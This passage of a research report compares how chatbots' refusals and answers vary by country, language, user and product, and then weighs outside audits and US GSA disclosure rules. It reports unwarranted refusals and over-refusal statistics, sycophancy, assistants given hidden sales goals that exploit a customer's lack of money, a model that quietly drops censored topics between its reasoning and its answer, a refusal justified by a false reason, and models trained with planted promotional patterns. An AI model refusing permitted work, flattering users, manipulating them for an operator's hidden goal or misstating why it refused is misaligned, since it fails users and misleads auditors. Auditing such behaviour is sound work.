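There is stronger evidence that answers vary with the country being discussed. In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested ten models while keeping the user's location and language constant. The models refused 34% of requests for critical material about five restrictive countries and 14% about five permissive ones. The comparison uses fewer than a third of the 13,524 usable replies, because only two of the Board's seven requests, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, asked for critical material. For each country, the Board named four targets, such as the president or the government as a whole, and repeated every request five times.

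The gap appeared only when models were asked to help someone criticise, and not in the other five requests. Models declined to give a yes-or-no political opinion 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive countries. They refused to justify or satirise violence against the authorities 94% of the time for permissive countries and 92% for restrictive ones.

The average also hides large differences between models. The table gives the refusal rates for flyers and limericks.

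| Model | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused fairly often to criticise either group, but at nearly the same rate for both. Google's two models behaved quite differently, so a single statement about how "Gemini" handles political speech would mislead users of at least one. The two models that never refused show that a developer can build a capable model that doesn't treat the groups differently.

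Speech laws may not be the whole explanation. The study classes Taiwan as permissive, and Taiwan has strong protection for free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive countries. Perhaps the model learned to treat Taiwan as a contested subject regardless of its laws.

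Ten countries are also too few for a precise estimate. The Board calculated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive countries, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 27.

When the models did offer opinions, they were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments than against permissive ones. Their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those answers, compared with 12% of the equivalent answers about permissive governments. A warning about prison is useful to someone planning a protest in Bangkok, but the same caution denies help to a user in Melbourne, where the protest is legal, and has little benefit.

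Lipphardt and colleagues found that answers also vary with the developer's home country, at least for China. DeepSeek's online service moderated 47.2% of its replies to prompts about Chinese subjects, compared with 20.4% for the other online models. The gap was smaller among the models the researchers ran themselves, at 36% for the Chinese models and 22.3% for the others. DeepSeek and Alibaba could not filter replies on the researchers' machines, so much of the difference must come from the trained models.

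### Which language the user writes in

Lipphardt and colleagues illustrate geographic variation in their abstract by comparing rates of soft moderation in German (14.3%) and Zulu (24.9%). These rates compare languages and are averaged over all the locations, so the Zulu figure would apply equally to someone writing in Zulu from Berlin. The comparison also makes the gap look larger than it is, because it leaves out outright refusals, or hard moderation. German prompts drew the most outright refusals of any language, 13.3%, and the researchers counted a reply that was both hard and soft only as hard. With both kinds included, the totals are 27.6% for German and 33.8% for Zulu, a gap of about six points instead of more than ten.

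The paper suggests two reasons for the Zulu result, both speculative. Models are trained on little Zulu text and may respond cautiously when uncertain about local norms. They also break long Zulu words into fragments, and a harmless fragment may resemble a forbidden word.

Models aren't always more cautious in smaller languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, such as "A refugee is known for...", in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 of the English sentences and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

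Most of GPT-5.2's refusals concerned race or ethnicity. It refused 17.8% of the English sentences about "a Black person". Zhang and colleagues call these false refusals, because the sentences were neutral and carried no harmful intent. Others may think a model should be cautious about completing a sentence about what a Black person tends to do. Either way, OpenAI's precaution worked only in English, which is unlikely to be what anyone at the company wanted.

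The researchers translated the sentences by machine, and native speakers found grammatical errors and some wrong names for groups. Zhang and colleagues say translation quality doesn't affect the difference in refusals. That seems too strong, since a model may not recognise a garbled name as sensitive, but bad translation is unlikely to explain all 169.

GPT-5.2's completions about race and ethnicity contained stereotypes 39.2% of the time in English and 51.2% in Swahili. Part of that rise may be because the model refused less often in Swahili, since a refusal contains no stereotype. The share of Gemini's stereotyped completions with a neutral tone rose from about 20% in English to 40% in Swahili. In more than half of the pairs, the English and Swahili completions differed in meaning. The study did not compare completions for two English wordings of the same sentence, so some of that difference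 might appear without any change of language.

A change of language can also lead a model to apply the wrong country's rules. Wang and Suresh asked models about public services without naming a country, and labelled 2,520 answers by hand. With no added instructions, the four American models gave China's rules in 42.9% of their answers to questions in Chinese and 0.4% of those in English. For the three Chinese models, the figures were 61.7% and 7.8%.

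An instruction to give only one answer removed most of the hedging. With that instruction, 74.5% of English-language answers across all seven models relied on American rules, and 53.3% of Chinese-language answers relied on China's. An operator might add such an instruction just to keep replies short, which would make a Chinese speaker in Canada more likely to read about the wrong pension system. Users may not notice that a fluent answer is about the wrong country, whereas a refusal would prompt them to look elsewhere.

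Microsoft's Copilot refused questions unevenly before GPT-5.2 did. An audit from around the time of the 2024 European elections found that Copilot blocked election questions far less often in Greek than in English. The product has changed since then.

The kind of state media text that *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* counted may explain some differences in what models say. Such counts can suggest which languages to test, but they don't measure how much the text affects models' answers, because developers filter the training text and then train the model further.

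### Who is asking

There is less evidence about differences between users in the same place who write the same language. Researchers usually describe an imaginary person in the prompt, because they can't easily open thousands of accounts with different ages and histories. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models were particularly sycophantic (excessive in their praise, agreement or reassurance) towards users presented as Hispanic.

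According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has similarly reported in a system card that its own models' preferences shifted substantially in tests depending on who asked and how. The tests covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about welfare.

These studies describe the user in a prompt, which does not reproduce what a company knows about an account holder. OpenAI knows the stated age of the fifteen-year-old in Toronto and may have months of her conversations. OpenAI's tests of its rules for teenagers come closer, but they check whether the models meet the company's standard, not how much the answers she gets differ from an adult's. Readers can therefore still only infer from OpenAI's rules whether she would get the same flyer as an adult.

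### Which product the user has opened

Most of the measurements above come from models that researchers accessed through an API or ran on their own machines. The public usually uses apps and websites, where the same model can behave differently.

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared website and API replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash and from GPT-5 in ChatGPT. According to a summary by Circumvention Corpus, a collection of censorship research findings, the study used 100 sensitive statements. GPT-4o judged that 18% of replies on the websites were moderated, compared with 9% through the API for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. Neither Google nor OpenAI discloses separate policies for its website and API, according to the summary.

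The size of the gap depends heavily on which model judges the replies. For ChatGPT, the website's rate was 1.4 times the API's when GPT-4o judged and 15.6 times when Claude did. Both results put the website higher, but they are too far apart to support quoting a single figure.

The gap also varied by subject. Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, reports that Gemini's website was seven times as likely as its API to moderate replies about sexuality and twice as likely to moderate replies about politics. For a group of miscellaneous offensive subjects, the API was stricter. The test used only 100 statements, so the sevenfold figure must be based on only a few replies. Lantern also reports that Gemini's replies were shorter on the website, averaging 1,746 characters against 2,333 through the API, while ChatGPT's were about twice as long on the website. A filter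 that only blocked finished replies would not make them longer, so OpenAI must have been changing something else too.

The earlier study by Lipphardt and colleagues compared DeepSeek's online service with a downloaded copy of its model. The online service gave soft-moderated replies 26.8% of the time and the downloaded copy 23.2%. (The paper's abstract and conclusion appear to reverse these figures.) On religion in China the gap was much wider, about 41% online and 24% offline. The downloaded copy is nominally the same model, so these differences probably come from what DeepSeek adds around it or how the company runs it.

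Behaviour other than refusals can also change between a website and an API. In the largest comparison of the two so far, Klem and Peters tested sycophancy in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek with 57,000 replies. They took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where other members had said yes. They then checked whether each model comforted the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's version of events.

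Replies on the websites were generally more sycophantic than replies through the API. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.56 times higher on the website. At that ratio, if 50% of replies through the API were sycophantic, 88% would be on the website. Klem and Peters think that instructions to be warm and supportive may be responsible, but they could not see the companies' instructions or control every setting.

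They found one exception in a separate test, which gave each model the same quarrel twice, told once by each party, and counted how often the model cleared both parties of blame. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of cases through its API and in 43% on its website. Someone who tested only the API would overestimate how eager to please DeepSeek is for most of its users, and would underestimate this for most of the other products.

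*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared how GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved in ChatGPT and through the API. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often as it did through the API, and its harmful behaviour was about half as intense. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT than through the API, but the gap was much smaller.

A business that builds on the API therefore can't reliably predict from ChatGPT how its own product will treat someone in distress. If the hotel in Hamburg had built its assistant on GPT-4o, a guest who mentioned suicidal thoughts might not have received the referral that ChatGPT would have given, unless the hotel had thought to ask for it.

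A product's task can also change the answers, even when its operator gives no instruction about values. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to compare pairs of countries, for example on which had the more interesting culture. The models answered either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The researchers compared every pair of settings for each model and question, and 37% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Every model moved towards countries of the Global South when it wrote the video script and towards richer countries when it had no context.

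In the same study, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models to weigh outcomes against each other, such as lives saved in different regions. The broad order of priorities held, but how much of one outcome the models would trade for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 from one setting to another. The study varied the writing task and not the company behind it, so this is indirect evidence about operators. Still, a homework app and a video app built on the same model would involve different writing tasks, so their answers could vary even though neither operator had made a deliberate change to report.

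The table brings the main results together. The sizes are not directly comparable, because the studies measured different things.

| Factor varied | Size of effect | What the design can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's internet connection (Lipphardt and colleagues) | 33.0% moderation from Russia, 29.8% on average; for Gemini on German politics, over 50% from India and about 29% from Brazil | How one model responds to different connections | Whether Russia is stricter, because fewer models were available there |
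| Location and web sources (Chen and Koudas) | Between countries, overlap in sources for "near me" questions fell by 0.43 for Gemini (connection) and 0.28 for ChatGPT (declared location) | The effect beyond chance, and which signal each model follows | Effects on political answers or in consumer apps |
| Location added to the prompt (Col and Chan) | Place names in 3.8% to 31.7% of answers, from at most 0.04% | That location data affects unrelated answers | Subtler changes in attitude or quality |
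| Country in question (Oversight Board) | 34% refusals for restrictive countries, 14% for permissive ones | The effect of the subject, with location and language held constant | The cause, or what users inside those countries see |
| Language, refusals (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 refused 169 of 4,900 prompts in English, none in Swahili | That a precaution can fail to carry over to another language | Whether other languages or well-translated prompts give the same result |
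| Language, national rules (Wang and Suresh) | China's rules in 42.9% of American models' answers in Chinese, 0.4% in English | Which country a model assumes when nobody names one | Whether users notice, or what happens in longer conversations |
| Website or API, sycophancy (Klem and Peters) | Odds up to 7.56 times higher on the website; DeepSeek reversed on one measure, at 43% against 82.3% | What people meet in the consumer product | Which instruction, filter or setting causes the gap |
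| Writing task (Trhlik and colleagues) | Significant differences in 37% of comparisons | That a model's preferences depend on the job it is doing | Differences between real operators |

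## Can outside audits find differences that are not published?

Researchers found most of the gaps between languages, countries and products without the developers' help, by sending prompts and counting the replies. Such outside audits are good at detecting large, general differences but much worse at finding a rule that affects only a few questions, and they seldom show what caused a difference.

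### How a paired audit works

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether ChatGPT refuses political requests more often in Bangkok than in Melbourne. In a paired audit, she sends the same requests from both cities and compares the results. Most of the effort goes into keeping everything else the same. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the same companies' APIs in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, and most of their precautions would also suit a comparison of two cities.

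1. Change one factor, here the city, and keep every request in English.
2. Hold the rest fixed. Wang and colleagues created new accounts with matching settings and subscriptions, turned off memory and chat history, and opened a new chat for every question. They sent each prompt to all the versions within seconds, so that a model update could not affect only one side.
3. Repeat each prompt. They asked every question five times and spread the attempts across several accounts.
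4. Confirm the vantage point, which is the network location that a request comes from. Services that route traffic through other countries sometimes misreport where their servers are, so Lipphardt and colleagues checked each location against an independent database.
5. Classify the replies blind. For *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 300 replies without knowing which model had written each one or what instructions it had received.
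6. Compare within each model, since the available models may differ from place to place, as they did in Russia.

Auditors cannot verify or control every test condition. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that a website and an API were running the same version of a model. They also could not switch off Gemini's web search, so they added a request not to use it. Chen and Koudas's results suggest that connecting through Bangkok may not be enough to make ChatGPT treat the auditor as a Thai user.

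### How many prompts an audit needs

The number depends mainly on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. Auditors usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that isn't real, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. If the true rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, the standard formula for the number of replies in each group is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

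The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With soft moderation rates of 14.3% in German and 24.9% in Zulu, the top of the fraction is about 2.46 and the bottom about 0.0112, which gives 219 replies per group. If the Zulu rate were 15.3%, the top would be about 1.98 but the bottom would shrink to 0.0001, so the auditor would need about 19,800 replies per group, 90 times as many.

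The table applies the formula to some of the gaps researchers have reported. Its last column assumes a rate of 150 questions every three hours. Wang and colleagues queried the websites at this rate to avoid burdening the companies and setting off bot detection.

| Gap to detect | Rates | Replies per group | Time for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of permissive and restrictive governments | 14% and 34% | 71 | 3 hours |
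| Soft moderation in German and Zulu | 14.3% and 24.9% | 219 | 9 hours |
| Moderation on average and from Russia | 29.8% and 33.0% | 3,300 | 5½ days |
| A gap of one percentage point | 14.3% and 15.3% | 19,800 | 33 days |

If an audit takes 33 days, the developer may replace the model before the audit is finished. Testing through an API would be faster, but the public doesn't use the API, so the results may not match what the public sees.

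These figures also assume that every reply is independent, but repeated replies to one prompt are not. When Wang and colleagues put the same question to a chatbot's website twice, both attempts were right or both were wrong 94.8% of the time, so the second attempt added little information. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per prompt and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely those attempts resemble each other. With five attempts and a ρ of 0.8, the multiplier is 4.2, so the 219 replies become about 920, from 184 different prompts. An auditor who put 44 prompts to ChatGPT five times each would have 220 replies but only as much evidence as 52 independent replies would give. Using the same prompts in both cities recovers some of this loss, because an especially provocative prompt will raise the refusal rate in both.

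Auditors still need to repeat their tests, because a single reply can mislead. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* tested whether models would refuse to repeat Wikipedia pages. GPT-4.1 never refused the page on anti-abortion movements in routine checks, but it refused 75 of 100 further requests for the same page.

An auditor who makes many comparisons will also find some differences by chance. Wang and colleagues compared website and API accuracy for 63 combinations of chatbot and test. With a 5% risk of a false positive in each comparison, they could expect about three false positives even if the websites and APIs behaved identically, so they applied a stricter threshold.

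### Rules that affect only a few questions

A government may care about a single subject, and a rule on that subject will affect very few of the things people ask. Suppose it affects one prompt in 1,000. The chance that n random prompts all miss it is 0.999ⁿ, so an auditor needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of triggering the rule at least once, and she might dismiss a single odd refusal as an accident. If all 3,000 replies look normal, she can conclude only that any rule probably affects fewer than about one prompt in 1,000.

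An auditor can find a difference far more easily if she already suspects the subject. Twenty requests about the Thai king, repeated a few times from each city, could expose a strict ban that thousands of random questions might miss. Thailand's law is public, so she knows to ask about the king. She has no such lead if an official privately asks a company to soften its model's answers about a particular businessman.

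The Wikipedia tests show how much it helps auditors to know which topics to check. The researchers took most of their 421 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that earlier research had found heavily censored on the Chinese web. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of all the pages in English, but about 31% of those on the 20 Chinese topics. An auditor without that list could have concluded from the overall figure that DeepSeek refused very little.

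Once auditors have found a sensitive subject, they can change single words to look for the trigger. For *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, researchers replaced terms about European elections with terms about American ones and kept the rest of each prompt the same. Microsoft's Copilot then blocked 74% of the Dutch prompts, up from 39%. Audits therefore find broad patterns better than narrow rules, unless the auditor knows where to look.

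### How the classifier changes the result

Lipphardt and colleagues used other models to label the 700,000 replies because there were too many for people to read. Three models labelled outright refusals and broadly agreed, with average rates between about 7% and 10%. The labels differed far more for soft moderation, meaning evasive or diluted answers. Gemini found it in 15.7% of replies and ChatGPT in 16.7%, while a classifier that the researchers had trained themselves found it in 53.9%.

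Lipphardt and colleagues trust their own classifier more. Two people checked over 12,000 of its classifications and judged 91% of them correct. But the researchers generated much of its training material by giving ChatGPT 102 unsafe prompts and 102 harmless ones, such as a remark about sunny weather. A classifier could do well on that material by learning to recognise sensitive subjects instead of evasive answers.

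Its results for WizardLM, a model without safeguards, suggest that it learned more than that. It flagged only 13.2% of WizardLM's replies, although the subjects were just as sensitive. ChatGPT flagged 42.1%, possibly because of objectionable content in the replies. The tools seem to have measured different things under the same name, so a headline such as "half of answers are moderated" means little unless readers know which tool produced the figure.

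A comparison between two cities can still be valid with a biased classifier if the bias is the same in both. Comparisons between languages are riskier, because a classifier that is less accurate in Zulu than in German could show a difference where none exists.

Even punctuation can change an audit's result. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models how to treat Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in matters such as housing and childcare. In one set of tests, Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. The program that counted refusals searched for phrases such as "I can't", and at first it missed 20 refusals that used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. The ratio was 1.15 before the researchers corrected this error.

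Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring the remaining answers, which would have removed this difference. Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and scored them with seven common tools, but none detected it. The tools score one reply at a time, and a polite refusal looks harmless unless someone compares how often each group is refused. The researchers recommend reporting each group's refusal rate separately from any bias in the answers.

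Labelling is also a large part of an audit's cost. Lipphardt and colleagues spent 5,104 euros over about three and a half months, or less than one cent per reply, excluding salaries and the purchase of servers. Of this, 989 euros went on classifying replies, 3,015 euros on running their own servers for the tests, and the rest on access to the online models and connections through other countries. They tested only a selection of the prompts, without repeats. They estimate that testing every prompt in every language and location would have cost about ten times as much, even without the five repeats they wanted.

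A university or a campaign group can afford an audit like this once. Repeating it for every new model would be much harder.

### Testing with accounts, and the risks to researchers

Auditors prefer APIs because they are easy to automate, but they may be unable to make an API behave like the public website. Wang and colleagues tried to do this by adding copies of the companies' system prompts that were circulating online, but this reduced the average accuracy gap between website and API only from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. Changing the other settings the companies offer did not reliably close the gap either. Auditors who want to know what the public sees therefore have to use the product the public uses, usually with an account.

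Auditors can also use accounts to study differences between users. Volunteers can share what they see, but *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that audits that rely on people are hard to scale and don't let the auditor construct alternative versions of the same user. Researchers therefore create artificial accounts, known as sock puppets, that differ in one respect. To test how age affects what the fifteen-year-old in Toronto sees, they could open two accounts with different ages and request the flyer from each. ChatGPT also estimates users' ages, so they would have to keep the adult account's messages from sounding like a teenager's.

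Audits that use fake accounts are fragile because companies try to detect those accounts. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers matched each account's language, time zone and internet address to the United States, but they still ran into bans and failed address checks at first. After adjusting the settings, they lost one more account because its address appeared to be outside the country. A ban during an audit can remove the accounts that behave differently from the rest.

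Researchers may also be breaking the companies' rules. Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may forbid automated use of a website, even for research, and that anyone who repeats their work could face legal obstacles. Giving a false age or location may break other terms. In some countries, sending the prompt may itself be dangerous. A Thai researcher who requests the flyer from within Thailand could be taking a greater risk than a foreign researcher who connects through a server in Bangkok.

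*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbour that would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions over their tests, provided they disclose problems responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers don't need to wait for a law, because they can put permission to test and a promise not to retaliate in their own terms. Without that promise, a company can end an embarrassing audit by closing the researchers' accounts, without going to court.

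### Why replies rarely reveal the cause

Suppose an auditor makes no mistakes and finds that ChatGPT refuses twice as often in Bangkok. A regional instruction, a filter, a different model or different search results could each produce the same refusals.

Response times alone are weak evidence of filtering because short replies take less time to write, whatever the reason they are short. Lipphardt and colleagues found that moderated replies took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for others, and suggest that filters may be stopping some requests early. But the moderated replies were also less than half as long.

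GPT-4.1's explanation for one refusal was no more reliable than Claude's was for the Erdoğan flyer. The model declined to repeat the Wikipedia page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, partly on the grounds that the page was too long, but it had repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

Jiang and colleagues tested the problem directly by setting up customer assistants for imaginary businesses and giving some of them a sales goal. They wrote the hidden instructions themselves, so they knew which assistants had a sales goal. They collected 619,600 replies from 15 models. In one example, a customer who is short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the operator's instructions told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's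 lack of money as the reason.

The researchers then trained detectors that read only the conversation, as an outside auditor would. Given the customer's message and the reply, the best detector could tell whether a sales pitch exploited the customer's situation 83% of the time. The detectors were much worse at telling whether the pitch came from an operator's instruction or from the model's own habits. When the instruction told the assistant to hide its goal, they scored between 53% and 61% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Two people who tried some of the same cases were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the detectors on examples of hidden goals raised the score to 84% on models the detectors had not seen before, but a real auditor may not know how a goal is being hidden and so which examples to train on.

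The guest in Hamburg could also notice that the booking assistant kept recommending the most expensive room, but could not prove that the hotel had told it to. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals. An auditor could then look up the hotel's goal instead of guessing it.

### What more access reveals

Some models display their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can compare the reasoning with the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had censored and asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each one. It refused or returned nothing for only 12. For another 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but the answer contained none of them. An auditor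 who counted only refusals and empty responses would have missed 72 of these 84 cases.

The researchers found no such answers among 20 topics unrelated to China, but 20 is too few for a firm comparison. If the true rate for those topics were also 11.1%, there would be nearly a one-in-ten chance of seeing none. The share of keywords that carried over from the reasoning to the answer, a broader measure, was significantly lower for the sensitive topics.

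Qiu and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and asked it to produce answers. Words such as "transparency" and "objective" often appeared in V3's answers but not in R1's. That suggests something changed between R1's reasoning and its final answers, although V3 might just write differently. The comparison can't show whether training data, fine-tuning or a later filter was responsible.

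Auditors can learn more from models they can download. Running a model on their own machines rules out company filters and hidden instructions, and lets them examine the numerical patterns inside it. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) built a catalogue of the patterns that four models share, then looked for patterns in a fifth model that the catalogue could not explain.

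To check the method, the researchers secretly trained two models to promote things such as a fictional dessert brand. The method ranked the planted pattern first in all six runs. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where they had planted nothing, they found a group of patterns linked to emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest and putting public order ahead of individual rights. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed the model's political answers but not its answers to 100 unrelated prompts.

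This is stronger evidence than a count of replies, because the researchers intervened and saw the effect. But it can't show that anyone at Alibaba intended the pattern. "Unusual" means only that the four comparison models lacked the pattern, so a bias shared by all five would not count as unusual. Outsiders can't use the method on ChatGPT because it requires the model's internal files.

Repeated testing needs no special access and can show when a model's behaviour changed. The Wikipedia tests, which run automatically every two weeks, detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the following week, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, while Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion medication.

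The timing in Texas is suggestive, but the rise in GPT-5's rate came from only two pages, where the model objected to medical instructions and doses. With 52 categories tracked, some changes will coincide with the news by chance. The researchers say they can only speculate about the reason. They count only explicit refusals, so part of the drop in the overall rate, from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5, may be because GPT-5 more often evades requests without openly refusing them.

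A one-off audit can go out of date without anyone noticing. Three months after the Copilot study, its researchers found by chance that the share of blocked election prompts had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. Readers of the first results would have had no reason to suspect the change.

Only someone with confidential access can settle most questions about what causes a difference in a closed product's behaviour. An auditor inside OpenAI could read the system prompt, see which filter stopped a reply and switch off one component at a time. If the gap between replies in Bangkok and Melbourne disappeared when she turned off a filter for Thailand, she would know that the filter caused it. If the gap remained after she removed every regional instruction and filter, the cause would more likely be in the trained model. The public would have to trust her findings unless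 the company let her publish the evidence.

### Whether audits can replace disclosure

Audits can check a published list of deliberate differences, but they can't replace it. If OpenAI announced that it blocked criticism of the Thai king only for users in Thailand, an auditor wouldn't need thousands of random prompts to find the rule. She could test whether the restriction applied only in Thailand by asking about the king from inside and outside the country. The list would also help her interpret other refusals, since one that matched no entry would suggest either an omission from the list or an unintended effect of training.

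Such a list would not include emergent differences that the developer had never looked for. For example, outsiders ran the test that found GPT-5.2's uneven refusals in English and Swahili. Developers could run the same tests more cheaply and with fewer obstacles, but outsiders would still need to repeat some of them to check that developers had not chosen only flattering prompts.

A company doesn't have to act on an outside audit, even a convincing one. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) notes that a chatbot's owner doesn't have to respond to one either, so auditors must work out for themselves why the answers differ.

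## What does the law already require developers to disclose?

Unlike outside audits, laws and signed contracts are binding on companies. Governments have used laws and contracts to get information from AI developers, though mostly for their own use. None of the American, European and Chinese rules described here requires developers to publish a list of how their models' behaviour varies by region, user and operator.

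### The US government's contract clause

The rule that comes closest to requiring this disclosure is a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the US government. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), published for comment in the Federal Register on 17 June 2026, would require contractors to say whether anyone had modified or configured a language model to comply with non-US law.

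Contractors would have to do so within 30 days of winning the contract, unless the contract set another date, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). They would also have to give 30 days' written notice before changing a model for that reason, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026).

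Suppose the US embassy in Bangkok bought a chatbot through GSA, and the developer had blocked criticism of the Thai king for everyone in Thailand. The contractor would have to tell the embassy that the developer had configured the model for foreign law. It might not have to say how, because the June draft, as Venable describes it, required contractors to disclose only whether a model had been configured this way. Any developer that sells in Europe has probably adapted its models to EU law in some way, so most contractors would answer yes, and the embassy would learn little.

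A notice of a later change would be more useful, because contractors would have to describe the change, the services it affected and its drawbacks, and explain how they had evaluated it and could reverse it. The embassy could therefore learn more about a restriction the developer added during the contract than about one present from the start.

GSA wanted to protect the government from hidden foreign influence. It asked for comments on whether the clause addressed the risk that changes to a model "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions" while the contractor stayed the same.

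### How the drafts differed, and what they missed

An earlier draft from March, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all AI systems, not only language models. Contractors would have had to disclose whether a system complied with "any non-U.S. federal government or commercial compliance or regulatory framework". A commercial framework could be an industry's security standard, so contractors would have had to report changes that had nothing to do with a government. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* interprets the phrase to cover both the EU's AI Act and the laws of US states.

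GSA dropped the reference to commercial frameworks in June, but Venable's summary still refers to "non-U.S. federal government" rules. That phrase could mean foreign rules or any rules except US federal ones. If the second reading is right, contractors would also have to report a change made to meet California's rules. Letson and colleagues describe the duty to give notice as covering non-US governments, which suggests that California's rules wouldn't count.

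The March draft also covered other sources of variation. A system that passed requests between models would have had to show officials which model it chose and why. Contractors would have had to provide, on request, existing documents about known biases, including biases from advertising, endorsements or political considerations.

A contractor could still comply with the foreign-law disclosure and leave out much of how its models' behaviour varies. If OpenAI fine-tuned a separate copy of a model for the UAE government, it could truthfully say that the copy used in Washington was unchanged. A private request from an official might not count as a statute, regulation or policy. The disclosure also doesn't cover emergent variation. For example, GPT-5.2 refused prompts in English that it completed in Swahili, but nobody had adapted it to a law to produce that difference.

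Changes made to satisfy the US federal government would not count either. The March draft would have required one such change by prohibiting systems sold to the government from refusing requests because of the company's discretionary policies. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) takes this to mean that a company could not rely on its usual safety guardrails or default refusals to turn down a government request. A federal employee might then get an answer that the same model refuses to give the public. The contractor and the agency would both know about this difference, but the draft did not require either to make it public.

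### The version that took effect in October

GSA issued its final clause at the end of September 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets it apply the clause before completing a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and also add it to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause took effect on 19 October. GSA planned to include it in its main catalogue of government-wide contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, is still to come.

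The disclosure about foreign law does not appear in Will's account of the main changes. GSA doesn't expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, so anyone who wants to know whether the disclosure was kept has to compare the final clause with the June draft. It is safer to treat the disclosure as a proposal than as a current duty.

The final clause does require contractors to tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes a model's answers more biased or less truthful, or that weakens its safeguards, whatever the cause. For example, if a model's answers about Thailand became less truthful for US officials, the contractor would have to report the change whether the developer had retrained the model to satisfy Thai law or a routine update had caused it by accident.

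This duty can therefore cover emergent variation, but it concerns changes over time rather than differences between places. A developer whose model had always written more gently about the king in Thai than in English would have nothing new to report.

The contractor also has to know about the change. Many agencies buy AI through a reseller, which may not know how the developer trained the model. In June GSA proposed separate duties for developers, system operators, integrators and service providers. The final clause instead passes duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. If a contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer handles no government data, so it may have no duty to tell the contractor anything.

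### Who sees what contractors disclose

Contractors report the information to the contracting officer, the government official in charge of the purchase. The clause doesn't require them to tell the public. The March draft also barred the government from releasing contractors' confidential documents unless a law required it. The June draft let contractors withhold source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and trade secrets. A developer could well argue that its system prompt is a trade secret.

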